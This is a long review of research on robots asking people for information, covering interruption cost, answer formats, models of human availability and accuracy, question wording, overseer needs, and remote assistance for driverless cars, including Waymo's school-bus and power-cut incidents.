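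Venkatakrishnan and colleagues recommend breaking complex questions into simpler ones, even if the agent then has to ask more often. Their study did not compare targeted queries with full-state ones, because no participant received a full-state query. The cubes could carry eight kinds of shape, so such a query might have required eight separate counts. The hard questions required a single number, as the medium ones did, and were harder because people had to count two kinds of shape and subtract. The most direct lesson is that a robot should ask for facts people can read off and do the arithmetic itself.

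Mannem and colleagues came closer to testing whether the length of an answer matters. People in their experiment walked to a workstation while remembering words. A sequence of three shapes identified each station, for example "cross, triangle, pentagon". The open question that people found distracting required them to recite all three shapes, while the yes/no questions named either a whole station or a single shape. So giving even a three-part description may be noticeably more distracting than answering yes or no.

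Questions from five metres away were also more distracting than no question. Whether the robot asked at the start or midway made no clear difference. The participants were students aged 18 to 22, mostly in science and engineering, and each exchange lasted about five seconds. They always did the trial without a question first, when they may have been more alert. A longer report or a task that is harder to resume could have a larger effect.

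The burden of robot questions is less well documented than later work suggests. Mannem and colleagues found a significant difference in only one of 27 comparisons on the memory task. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites their experiment as evidence that the timing, content and distance of a robot's questions all affected people's performance.

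### Working out what the robot needs

A person who volunteers information to a robot has to guess what it does not know. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of work separately from interruption. Eighteen people put away everyday objects in a simulated home and taught a robot about them, for example who owned a cup and what it was for. They wore smart glasses that shared their view with the robot.

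Each person tidied three sets of five objects. With one set, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. With another, the robot asked questions while they tidied, and with the third it saved its questions until they had finished. It asked at most three questions per object. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more of a burden:

| What participants rated | Person decides what to say | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
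|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload was nearly the same in all three conditions, but people found it much easier to keep track of what the robot needed when it asked them questions. One participant said they would not have thought to mention what a laptop was for or where it usually stood if the robot had not asked.

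A full-state query can create the same difficulty if the robot only asks the person to "describe the situation", because the person must guess which details belong to the robot's state. A form with a blank for each property removes this guesswork, but the person still has to understand and fill in each blank. Even when the robot asked specific questions, one participant could not tell whether it had no use for the remaining information or had overlooked it.

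The robot that saved its questions until the end lets us partly compare one long interruption with many short ones. People rated it slightly less disruptive than the robot that asked during the task, though the evidence for this difference was weak. But they had to remember what they had done, and one person went back to the table to look at an object again. In terms of the earlier calculation, saving up questions reduced the burden of interruptions, i, but increased the burden of each answer, r.

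The comparison is limited because the rating for recall comes from a single questionnaire item and the later questions differed in several ways at once. People answered them in a batch, after a delay and away from the table. Most participants were also students who had used smart devices, robots or headsets before.

Eleven participants preferred to answer questions during the task, five preferred to answer afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves what to say. One who liked being asked during the task said that a few interruptions were better than worrying later about what they had left out. Another participant wanted to answer in a comfortable place once the work was done. Hu and colleagues suggest checking whether a question still suits the moment before asking it, because their system sometimes asked about one object after the person had moved on to the next.

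How a robot words a question affects how much of its terminology a person has to learn. Williams and Scheutz, in *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, showed 30 people online different ways for a robot to ask which mug they wanted. Given a choice between "Would you like the red mug or the blue mug?" and a sentence beginning "I have an intention to know", 93% chose the first. The second was a fairly literal translation of how their robot's software represents such a question. Few designers would use that wording, but a list of internal property names on a screen could be just as hard for a non-expert to follow.

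### Exact answers and rough ones

Someone who knows only roughly where an object is can't give the single correct value that an oracle would. They can still describe the possible locations, and the format they answer in affects how much work this takes. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2025) compared three formats in a study of 28 staff at the US Naval Research Laboratory. A simulated robot had to put an umbrella in a colleague's bag without knowing where either object was.

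In one format, participants marked points on a map and used sliders to set the probability that the object was at each one. In another, they painted the map, making it brighter where the object was more likely to be. In the third, they marked points and ranked them from most to least likely. They didn't have to learn how the robot divided up a room in any of the formats, because the software assigned each mark to the nearest of the robot's stopping points, which participants couldn't see.

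Every participant used all three formats. Each time, the researchers told them three possible places for each object and how likely each place was, and they could refer to this while they worked. The experiment therefore measured the work of expressing an answer, but not the work of finding it.

| Measure | Exact probabilities | Painting | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in seconds | 151.5 | 140.7 | 108.8 |
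| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| Match with the true probabilities (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.73 | does not apply |
| Corrections needed to get the true order of places | 1.06 | 2.74 | 1.23 |
| Steps the simulated robot needed | 32.3 | 31.3 | 40.3 |

Ranking was significantly faster and easier to use than giving exact probabilities. It was also less mentally demanding, averaging 2.57 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.25, and nearly as accurate in putting the places in the right order. It was less certain that ranking was faster or easier to use than painting.

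Porfirio and colleagues then tested in simulation how well a robot could use the answers. The robot searched the suggested places from most to least likely until it found the object, then tried the remaining places if it ran out of suggestions. They ran 50 simulations for each answer. The robot took more steps on average with rankings, but no difference between any two formats was statistically significant. Painted maps worked about as well as exact probabilities even though they were the least accurate format, possibly because the paint spread over neighboring places, so the robot also searched near the spot the person had in mind.

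These results suggest that designers can often accept a rough answer and spare people the work of giving an exact one. They are only indirect evidence about full-state queries, because participants described just two objects, once, before the task began. The fastest format still took almost a minute per object. At that rate, describing the likely places of ten objects would take about nine minutes, although people would probably speed up with practice. Someone who is certain where everything is could answer much faster, because each object would need only one mark.

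Porfirio and colleagues describe their participants as novices, but the participants on average rated their familiarity with robots at 4.46 out of 7 and their programming experience at 4.82. People who have never programmed might find the sliders harder to use.

### Lists of options and yes/no questions

If there are only a few possible answers, the robot can list them. Williams and Scheutz describe evidence from Marge and Rudnicky (2015) that people prefer such lists even when a yes/no question would be more efficient. In that study, *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, 30 people online were shown a simulated search-and-rescue robot receiving spoken commands, some of them ambiguous, such as "Move to the table" in a room with more than one table. The participants typed what the robot should say in reply.

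Marge and Rudnicky expected yes/no questions to be more common when there were two candidates. "Do you mean the small table?" is shorter than a question that names both tables, and either answer identifies the right one. But 74% of the replies listed options or asked which of a set of features the object had, and only 14% were yes/no questions. The instructions ruled out vague questions such as "Which one?", which may have encouraged lists. The participants wrote the questions but never had to answer them, so the result shows what people think a robot should ask, not which question is less work to answer.

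To test how long such a list can be, Williams and Scheutz offered people a choice between a question that named every mug and the open question "Which mug would you like?" With two mugs, 70% preferred the list, but only 20% did with three, and between 7% and 13% with four to six. The study didn't test whether people would prefer a list of three to a series of yes/no questions.

A series of yes/no questions can interrupt a person more often than one question that lists the options. If a coin is equally likely to be in any of three places, a robot that asks about one place at a time needs one question a third of the time and two otherwise, or 1.67 on average. A robot that lists all three places needs only one. Hölscher's on-screen buttons avoid the problem of long spoken lists, because the person can see all the options at once.

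Terashima and colleagues reduced the answer to one button press. Their restaurant robot took orders and served food, and customers could press the button if it did something wrong. A language model then used the order and the robot's recent actions to work out what had failed, so the customer did not have to explain anything. The robot completed 43 of 50 tasks with the button available, compared with 21 of 38 in an earlier trial without it.

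The button accounts for only part of this improvement. It rescued eight tasks, but 35 of 50 (70%) succeeded without it, compared with 55% in the earlier trial. The two trials involved different customers. Customers with the button had to notice mistakes themselves, and some missed a mistake or saw one and did not press the button. A question from the robot would have spared them this work, but the robot cannot ask about mistakes it does not detect.

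### When a question takes work away

A person responsible for a robot has work to do even when the robot is not asking for help. Jiang and colleagues measured this with 20 people, most of them novices, who supervised a real robot as it explored an outdoor area and also had to check a steady stream of objects it had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without requests for help, one with requests triggered by fixed rules, and one with requests triggered by a policy that had learned when help was likely to be useful.

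| Measure | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Average number of requests | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored, in square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |

Workload was highest when the robot never asked for help. Participants said the requests saved them from having to watch the robot constantly and reminded them to return to it when they were busy checking objects. With the learned policy, they received fewer requests, and their workload was significantly lower than in either of the other sessions. Part of this reduction may have come from the robot getting stuck less, since it also explored the largest area.

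These requests were for action, but they lowered workload partly because supervisors knew when the robot needed attention. Supervisors can also learn this from a factual question, so an occasional question may reduce the workload of someone who would otherwise have to keep watching the robot. A person in a nearby office who has nothing to do with the robot doesn't get this benefit.

In some workplaces, interrupting someone can also harm other people. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) cites research that links interruptions of nurses to mistakes in giving medication, and large numbers of device alarms to alarm fatigue. When a hospital has many delivery robots, the rule that assigns their jobs also determines when staff receive requests for help. The paper's researchers knew of no earlier work measuring how such a rule spreads requests over busy and quiet periods. A planner with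 one fixed penalty per question would penalize a request during a medication round no more than one in a quiet hour.

Designers need to separate the burden of questions from that of the task to set more realistic penalties. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024), a study of robots that help people eat, did this by asking users how mentally burdened and how rushed they felt "because of the robot querying you". Users also rated their workload beforehand, so the researchers could measure the change. However, the robot's algorithm assumed the same starting workload for everyone. A simple way to test whether a full-state query is more of a burden than a set of targeted ones would be to ask people for these ratings after each.

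## Getting correct answers from people who are busy, absent or unsure

The oracle in the earlier planning models always replies and is always right. Rosenthal and colleagues wanted a lost robot to ask people in the offices it passes, but these people may be out, busy or mistaken. Their model, the Human Observation Provider POMDP (HOP-POMDP), gives each person a location, a query cost, an availability and an accuracy. A person can help only when the robot is at their office. *Availability* (α) is the probability that they answer, and *accuracy* (η) is the probability that an answer they give is right.

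When the robot asks where it is, one of three things can happen:

| What the robot observes | Probability | If α = 0.7 and η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 1 − α | 0.30 |
| The right location | α × η | 0.56 |
| A wrong location | α × (1 − η) | 0.14 |

An oracle is the special case in which both probabilities are 1, and an empty office has an availability of 0. The probabilities go into the observation function, so a standard POMDP planner can choose whom to ask and which route to take.

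A robot gains less from asking a person the same question again than from taking another sensor reading. Suppose it thinks two locations are equally likely and has a sensor that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. One reading raises its confidence to 80%, a second that agrees raises it to 94%, and a third to 98%. If the robot instead asks a person who is right 80% of the time, its confidence should stay at 80% however often they repeat their answer, because someone who has misread a door sign will make the same mistake each time. Asking again also doesn't help if the office is empty. If nobody replies, the robot in the HOP-POMDP gives up on the question and takes the best action it can without help.

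Asking a second person can add useful evidence, but only if the two people's mistakes are independent. If both have misread the same sign, the second answer adds little to the first.

### What the robot can learn from silence

In the two-location problem described earlier, a robot that asked an oracle for its location before the second move earned 9 on average. Rosenthal and colleagues replaced the oracle with a person at each location. In one of their examples, the person at location 2 replies 70% of the time and the person at location 3 replies 40%, and their replies are always correct.

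As before, B leads to location 2 and C to location 3 with probability 0.75, and the second move earns or loses 10. Asking subtracts 1 only if someone replies. If nobody replies, the robot's best move is the one that suits the more likely location.

| | Start with B | Start with C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a reply | 0.625 | 0.475 |
| Probability of silence at location 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Probability of silence at location 3 | 0.150 | 0.450 |
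| Average earned from replies | 0.625 × 9 = 5.625 | 0.475 × 9 = 4.275 |
| Average earned after silence | (0.225 − 0.150) × 10 = 0.75 | (0.450 − 0.075) × 10 = 3.75 |
| Total | 6.375 | 8.025 |

C is the better start, even though it usually takes the robot to the person who replies less often. Silence is more common at location 3, so a robot that gets no reply should raise its estimate that it is there. After C, the robot's best guess is already location 3, so silence raises its confidence from 75% to 86%. After B, its best guess is location 2, so silence lowers its confidence from 75% to 60%.

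If both people replied 55% of the time, silence would be equally likely at either location, as in *HARPS*, so it would leave the robot's belief at 75%. Each start would then be worth 7.2.

In an extreme case, the person at location 2 always replies and the person at location 3 never does, so the robot can be certain that silence means location 3. Starting with C would then be worth 9.75, more than the 9 with an oracle, because the robot usually gets its answer without anyone having to speak.

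That last result shows a weakness in the cost model. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that an ignored request did not bother the person, so, as they point out, the robot can take more risks in choosing whom to ask. But Fong and colleagues' volunteers ignored some questions because they were tired of them. If an ignored request also had a cost of 1, C would still be better than B, at 7.5 to 6, but the robot would no longer gain by asking where it expects no answer.

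Mistakes can remove the value of asking. If the same two people are right only 80% of the time, asking after C is worth 6.125, still more than the 5 the robot earns by moving at once. Asking after B is worth only 4.375, so the robot should not ask, because no answer would change its move. Even if it heard "location 3", it would still be slightly more likely to be at location 2, because the person there replies much more often.

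The robot's location is the entire state in this problem, so one accuracy figure per person is enough. A person describing a larger state could get any of its properties wrong, as in the container example.

### Learning who replies and who is right

A designer will rarely know these numbers before the robot starts work, so Rosenthal and colleagues let the robot estimate them as it goes, with an algorithm called LM-HOP. The robot asks because it does not know where it is, so it does not know whom it has asked either. LM-HOP therefore uses each reply or silence to update the estimates for everyone the robot might have asked, in proportion to how likely the robot thinks it is that it asked them.

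For example, suppose on its tenth run the robot has a belief of 0.75 for location 2 and 0.25 for location 3, and estimates both people's availability at 50%. If nobody replies, it lowers its estimate to 46.3% for the person at location 2 and 48.8% for the person at location 3. A reply would have raised them to 53.8% and 51.3%. Later runs change the estimates less, because the algorithm divides each adjustment by the number of runs so far.

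The robot has no correct answers to check replies against, so it judges a reply's accuracy by how well it fits what the robot already believed. For example, if the person at location 2 names location 2, the robot raises its estimate of that person's accuracy, and it lowers the estimate if they give any other answer.

Recomputing the plan after every question would take too long, so the robot does so only when the replies differ significantly from what its current plan assumes. If the plan assumes 70% availability and 65 out of 100 questions get a reply, the robot keeps the plan. If only 60 do, it makes a new one.

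Rosenthal and colleagues tested LM-HOP in simulation on the two-location problem. The robot began by assuming that nobody would ever reply. After 5,000 runs with people who were always right, it estimated their availability at 67% and 41%, compared with true values of 70% and 40%. The estimates are slightly too close together, as expected when each person gets some of the credit and blame due to the other. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that this sharing may prevent the estimates from ever reaching the true values. For example, someone who always replies will still get part of the blame for a neighbor who never does.

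A robot that expects no replies has no reason to ask, and if it never asks, it cannot discover that it was wrong. LM-HOP therefore sometimes takes random actions in order to learn. This experimentation lowers the reward in the short run:

| How the robot behaves | Average reward over 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Always explores | −0.215 |
| LM-HOP | 3.021 |
| Always follows its current best plan | 4.742 |
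| Knows the true values from the start | 5.577 |

The robot that never explored earned more on average than LM-HOP, but its results were erratic. It earned very little if it happened to try the path with lower availability first. The paper does not state which availabilities and accuracies these averages cover, so they cannot be compared with the 8.025 above.

LM-HOP recomputed its plan 30 to 40 times when it learned both quantities, whereas earlier methods needed thousands of recalculations or more on problems of similar size. But its estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to settle, even with only two people to learn about. At ten runs a day, a robot would need 100 to 200 days, and by then people may have changed offices or lost patience.

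An alternative is to survey people first about when they are available. Rosenthal and colleagues gathered availability data from 78 offices in their building and planned a route through the northern part, which has 37 offices. Instead of the shortest path, they chose a longer one with more people likely to be in. They calculated this route but did not report how often a robot following it got a correct answer.

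### Busy people and unhelpful people

An availability of 40% could describe someone who is usually in a meeting, or someone who is at their desk but ignores robots. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) separate these cases in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*. They had 140 people play an online game as an office worker who had to maintain computers before a deadline. A mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. People led it there correctly 29.3% of the time, clicked "can't help" 21.3% and ignored it 45.3%.

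Their model predicts the probability of help from a person's general helpfulness h, their current busyness b, and the share ρ of the robot's last five encounters with them in which it asked for something:

P(help) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

The average person has an h of 0. These are the predictions for that person:

| How busy the person is | Robot asks at one encounter in five | Robot asks at every encounter |
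|---|---|---|
| Free time (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help and still finish (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Just enough time for their own task (b = 1/3) | 7% | under 1% |

Frequent requests discouraged only people who had something else to do. Individuals also differed widely. In the middle row, with a robot that rarely asks, the probability is 78% for someone one standard deviation more helpful than average and 3% for someone one standard deviation less helpful.

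Nanavati and colleagues then tested the model with 100 more people. The robot met each person 20 times and lost 0.2 points for every request, answered or not. With the full model, it asked 7.8 times on average and got help 3.8 times. Versions that ignored either personal helpfulness or the person's situation asked about ten times and got slightly less help. The version that tracked only personal helpfulness resembles the HOP-POMDP but handled uncertainty about each person more carefully.

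These people were leading a robot to a room, which takes longer than naming a location, so the percentages may be too low for factual questions. The game also gave the robot an exact measure of how busy each person was, which a real robot would have to guess from cues such as walking speed. A robot that learns who is helpful will send more requests to those people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could place a disproportionate burden on women, and suggest penalizing the robot for repeatedly asking the same person.

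### Choosing what to ask, and where

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a robot that guides visitors around a university building. CoBot asks the visitor, who is already with it, to click on a map to show the robot where it is. A visitor who is new to the building may not know the way, but can read the label on a door.

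CoBot's software spreads the robot's possible locations around the point the visitor clicks, in a bell curve wide enough to allow for human error. If the click is a metre or two from the true spot, the robot can still correct its position later from its own sensor readings.

The robot can detect that it is lost in two ways. Its possible locations may be spread over too wide an area, or they may call for different moves. In a corridor, for instance, it can be unsure how far along it is even though it should drive straight on from any of its possible locations. On a route with twelve meetings, the robot asked 62 questions when either sign could trigger one, and only eight when both were required. The route took 1,653 seconds in total when the robot required both signs, 2,015 when it asked at either sign, and 1,692 when it never asked.

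Five visitors then tried CoBot on a shorter schedule. It asked each of them nearly the same number of questions, and four thought that was too many. Four would use it again, and the fifth would if it asked fewer questions. So people can disagree about whether a robot asks too much, and still accept its questions if they find it useful.

When a robot needs help in a particular place, nobody may be there. Rosenthal and Veloso, in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, argue that a robot that needs someone to press a lift button should plan a trip to an occupied office and bring a person back, rather than wait at the lift. This suits physical tasks better than factual questions, which the robot can usually ask anyone who knows the answer.

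Someone may also be present and willing to help but unable to tell what the right answer is. In *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance*, Cai and Mostofi consider a surveillance robot that sends images to a remote operator. Before the robot asks about an image, their software predicts how likely a person is to answer correctly. If the image is too poor, the robot can gather more data first, perhaps by moving closer. Unlike the HOP-POMDP, which assigns an accuracy to each person, this method predicts accuracy for each question.

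### What to put in the question

Wording affects accuracy too. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (2010) identified the five features that designers most often include in a question when software asks people to classify data: the software's uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of detail in that context, a predicted answer and a request for feedback.

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey then tested similar features with robots. *Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post about the work, describes two experiments with 48 people in Pittsburgh. In one, a toy robot watched people build with blocks and asked for help recognizing the pieces. In the other, a mobile robot led people through a building and asked for help finding a room. Everyone had a time limit and could ignore the robot, much like a busy office worker. The experimenters controlled the robots behind the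 scenes.

The questions combined four kinds of information: context about the robot's surroundings, the robot's own guess, its uncertainty about that guess, and feedback about the sensors it had used. This combination produced the most accurate answers in both experiments, and did better than the one a group of specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would work best. That is a good reason to test wording on people instead of relying on a designer's judgment.

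According to *Ask The Right Question*, people needed context to answer correctly. They also took more care when the robot expressed uncertainty, even though they did not seem to be aware that it was uncertain. A robot might therefore get better answers by saying that it is unsure, which takes only a few words and doesn't require the person to report anything extra.

### When people agree with a wrong guess

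Including the robot's own guess is riskier. It can save work, since confirming "I think I am outside the kitchen" is easier than describing a location. But someone in a hurry may agree without looking, and a robot that asks only when it is lost will often guess wrong.

Suppose a robot considers two locations possible and gives the first a 60% probability. A person who looks around is right 80% of the time. If the robot shows its guess and the person agrees without looking half the time, the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 70%. If the robot assumes that the person always looks, a yes also raises its confidence too much, from 60% to 86% instead of 69%.

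A no is as informative as before, because only someone who has looked would disagree. It still leaves the robot 73% sure that it is at the second location. A planner can therefore correct for the problem by giving less weight to a yes than to a no.

Accuracy scores can hide this effect. If the robot's guess were right 90% of the time, the same habit of agreeing would raise the share of correct answers from 80% to 85% but give the robot less new information. Researchers testing question wording should therefore report accuracy separately for questions where the robot guessed wrong.

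The learning rule in LM-HOP raises a person's estimated accuracy when their answer fits the robot's existing belief, so someone who always agreed with a displayed guess would soon appear highly accurate. A designer could guard against this by randomly leaving the guess out of some questions and comparing the answers. Yes/no questions are harder to test this way because a question like "Am I outside the kitchen?" already contains a guess.

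### Asking people who do not know the robot's terms

People can also fail because they do not know what the robot is referring to. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, using a browser game in which a robot has failed and needs help. They had 62 people write requests on the robot's behalf and 178 others try to carry them out. Only some of these listeners saw reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts. None could ask for clarification, so they had to rely on the first message.

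The study's labels "experts" and "novices" refer only to what participants saw on their screens. Both groups were about equally familiar with robots, and most participants who named a field worked or studied in computing, engineering or robotics. People with no technical background might have found the requests even harder.

For the 321 requests with results from both informed and uninformed listeners, informed listeners succeeded 76.9% of the time and uninformed ones 60.1%. Over all 1,302 attempts, the difference was larger, with success rates of 76.2% and 47.9%. The difference remained in most statistical checks, but not in one that compared each listener's overall success rate. Uninformed listeners also reported a higher workload, averaging 47.4 out of 100 compared with 37.7 for informed listeners. In both groups, people who rated a request as clearer tended to report less work.

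The repair task shows most plainly what a request needs to contain. Listeners had to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", and had up to four attempts:

| What the request used to identify the parts | Number of requests | Informed listeners who succeeded | Uninformed listeners who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features, such as colour and shape | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
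| Visible features only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

A part's name alone was almost useless to listeners who could not see the labels. They succeeded far more often when the request also described the part, and listeners who could see the labels did no worse. People chose their own wording for the requests, so those who described the parts may also have written better requests in other ways. Still, listeners without labels had no way to work out which part was the Vornak, so a description was their only useful clue.

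The gap was smallest in a task where listeners searched a building for an object, because they could learn the rooms' names by walking into them. Ekpo and colleagues conclude that a request should focus on what the person cannot easily discover on the spot. In the box task, a robot should make clear which box it means, by pointing or describing it, and can leave the person to open the box and look for the coin.

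These were requests for action, but a robot asking a factual question also has to identify what it is asking about. It has to describe one object and one property clearly for a targeted query, but everything in the state for a full-state query.

The gap between informed and uninformed listeners remained even though the people writing the requests knew that their listeners might lack information. It also remained when language models wrote the requests. Ekpo and colleagues had three models write one request each for eight situations, and tested these on 70 people. Informed listeners succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed ones 57.5%. In all four tasks, uninformed listeners did better with the models' requests than earlier uninformed listeners had done with requests written by people, but these results came from separate experiments.

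Among existing requests, a method that favored those with the most task information picked ones that worked for 87.5% of informed listeners but 25% of uninformed ones. A method that predicted success for listeners in general picked requests that worked for 62.5% of each group. Each method chose only eight requests, so the percentages are rough. Both methods had to send everyone the same message. A robot that knew whether it was talking to a technician or a visitor could give the technician the part's name and the visitor its colour and shape.

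## What a robot's questions give a human overseer

An *overseer* is a person responsible for noticing a robot's mistakes and stopping or correcting them. Answering a robot's questions lets an overseer influence what it believes, but not directly control what it does. With both full-state and targeted queries, the person supplies facts and the planner chooses the action. Someone who reports that a container is full can expect the robot to carry it carefully, because the penalty is 10 for a spill and 2 for careful carrying. If the designer had mistakenly set the spill penalty at 1, the robot would carry the full container at normal speed even after a correct answer.

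The robot also decides when to ask and what to ask about. A person who can only answer cannot raise a different problem, reject a plan or stop the robot. In the *HARPS* experiment, this kind of restriction led one participant to give the drone false information to steer it away from a town. Whichever kind of question the robot asks, an overseer also needs a stop control and a way to speak without being asked.

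### Narrow questions and fuller exchanges

The case for narrow questions is that people are more likely to keep answering them, and that each one draws attention to something the robot cannot settle alone. This matters most when one person oversees several robots and cannot watch them all.

But a question about container 2 may draw attention away from container 1. Someone who reports the full state has to look at all the containers, and may notice a problem the robot has missed. They will also know more about the situation if they later have to take over.

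*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice problems when they have a wide view and the robot asks no questions. Twenty-seven staff and PhD students supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Their screen showed the robot's map, planned route and camera images. Participants could step in once per run by placing a waypoint, which ended the run. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

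The 11 novices stepped in earliest, usually after an obvious sign such as the robot standing still. The five experienced operators gave it more time to recover by itself. Help from experienced and intermediate operators increased the area the robot explored, but help from novices made no significant difference. Novices were still about as confident in their interventions as experienced operators, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. Intermediate operators averaged 4.2.

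In one run, the robot had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. Some of the others may not have had the chance, because stepping in earlier ended the run. Still, the result suggests that even with a wide view, people can miss a poor choice when the robot seems to be working normally.

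This weakens the case for fuller exchanges, although watching a screen is more passive than reporting each property, and the study did not test whether filling in a report makes people more alert. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, but the difference between novices and experts was not significant. A robot that asks only when it is stuck would not have asked about the tunnel either.

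### When the robot is confident and wrong

The main weakness of letting the robot choose its questions is that it asks only about what it doubts. Suppose a container has a 0.5 chance of being full, but the robot puts the chance at 0.01. It expects to lose 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 by carrying the container at normal speed, and 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 if it first learns whether the container is full. It therefore values the answer at 0.08. Getting an answer carries a penalty of 0.5, so the robot doesn't ask.

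The true expected loss at normal speed is 10 × 0.5 = 5. A correct answer would reduce this to 1, so the answer is worth 4, fifty times the robot's estimate. An appropriately uncertain robot could at least carry the container carefully and lose only 2.

A full-state query fails in the same way if the robot uses the same mistaken belief to decide whether to ask. If container 1 is the only container, the robot also values a full report at 0.08. The query can still reveal the mistake by luck if the robot asks for another reason. With containers 2 and 3 from the earlier example, the robot would value a full report at 0.08 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.08. This exceeds the penalty of 1.5 for reporting three properties, so the robot would ask and would also learn about container 1. If an interruption added another 1 to the penalty, it would not ask.

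Even a correct answer may not change what an overconfident robot does. Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance that the container is full, and a person who is right 95% of the time says that it is full. By Bayes' rule, the robot's estimate rises to only 16%. The robot carries a container carefully only if this chance is above 20%, so it would still carry this one at normal speed.

Neither kind of question covers a hazard that is missing from the robot's model. If the state records only whether each container is full, a complete and correct report won't mention that one has a loose lid. The person may notice the lid while checking, but they need a way to tell the robot about it, and the robot needs a way to use that information.

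### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless vehicles already use questions of this kind on public roads. A vehicle that meets a confusing situation can contact a trained employee, who may be hundreds of miles away. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. For the trucking company Aurora, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explained that staff supply information or advice while the truck remains in control. The companies' replies describe different degrees of influence:

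| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does with their input |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | answer questions and suggest paths when the car asks | uses or rejects the advice |
| Zoox | assess the scene or suggest a path | decides whether and how to follow the guidance |
| May Mobility | suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | can reject, adjust or delay them |
| Aurora | give information or advice when the truck asks | follows it only if it finds a safe way to do so |
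| Tesla | give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph | lets staff take over only at 2 mph or less |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars. Staff do not monitor particular cars. According to Waymo's letter, an exchange typically lasts seconds, and the employee then returns to a general pool to take the next request from any car. The questions range from whether a car is clean to how to get around an obstacle, and staff need separate certification for each type.

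This arrangement lets a small team support a large fleet, but the person who answers has not followed the car's journey, so they have to understand each scene from scratch. Waymo also assesses staff on correctness and handling time, which could discourage them from studying a scene for longer. Zoox shows its staff what the car detects by sight and sound and what it plans to do, so they can compare its interpretation of the scene with their own.

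Outsiders can't easily judge how much oversight this provides. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its system performs, because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. A car may also ask less because it understands more or because it is wrongly confident, so regulators would need to know how often cars made mistakes without asking, as well as how often they asked.

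Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Three recent problems at Waymo show how the combination can fail.

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car asked a remote employee, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

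This was a specific question about a visible fact, and a trained person still answered it incorrectly. The NTSB has not yet determined why. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the employee outdated information, but the employee was in Michigan, not overseas.

The car's ability to reject advice did not prevent the mistake. This safeguard is probably weakest for the facts a car asks about, because the car asks when its sensor data are inconclusive. A planner can allow for this by weighing the consequences of a wrong answer. Suppose a car estimates a 50% chance that the bus's signals are active, and staff are right 99% of the time. If they answer "no", the chance is still 1%. If illegally passing the bus is more than 100 times as bad as waiting, the car should keep waiting or ask someone else.

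Waymo had already updated its software because of school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a bus but started moving again before its signals stopped. The January incident happened a month after that recall.

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the sudden increase in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for replies that they added to the congestion.

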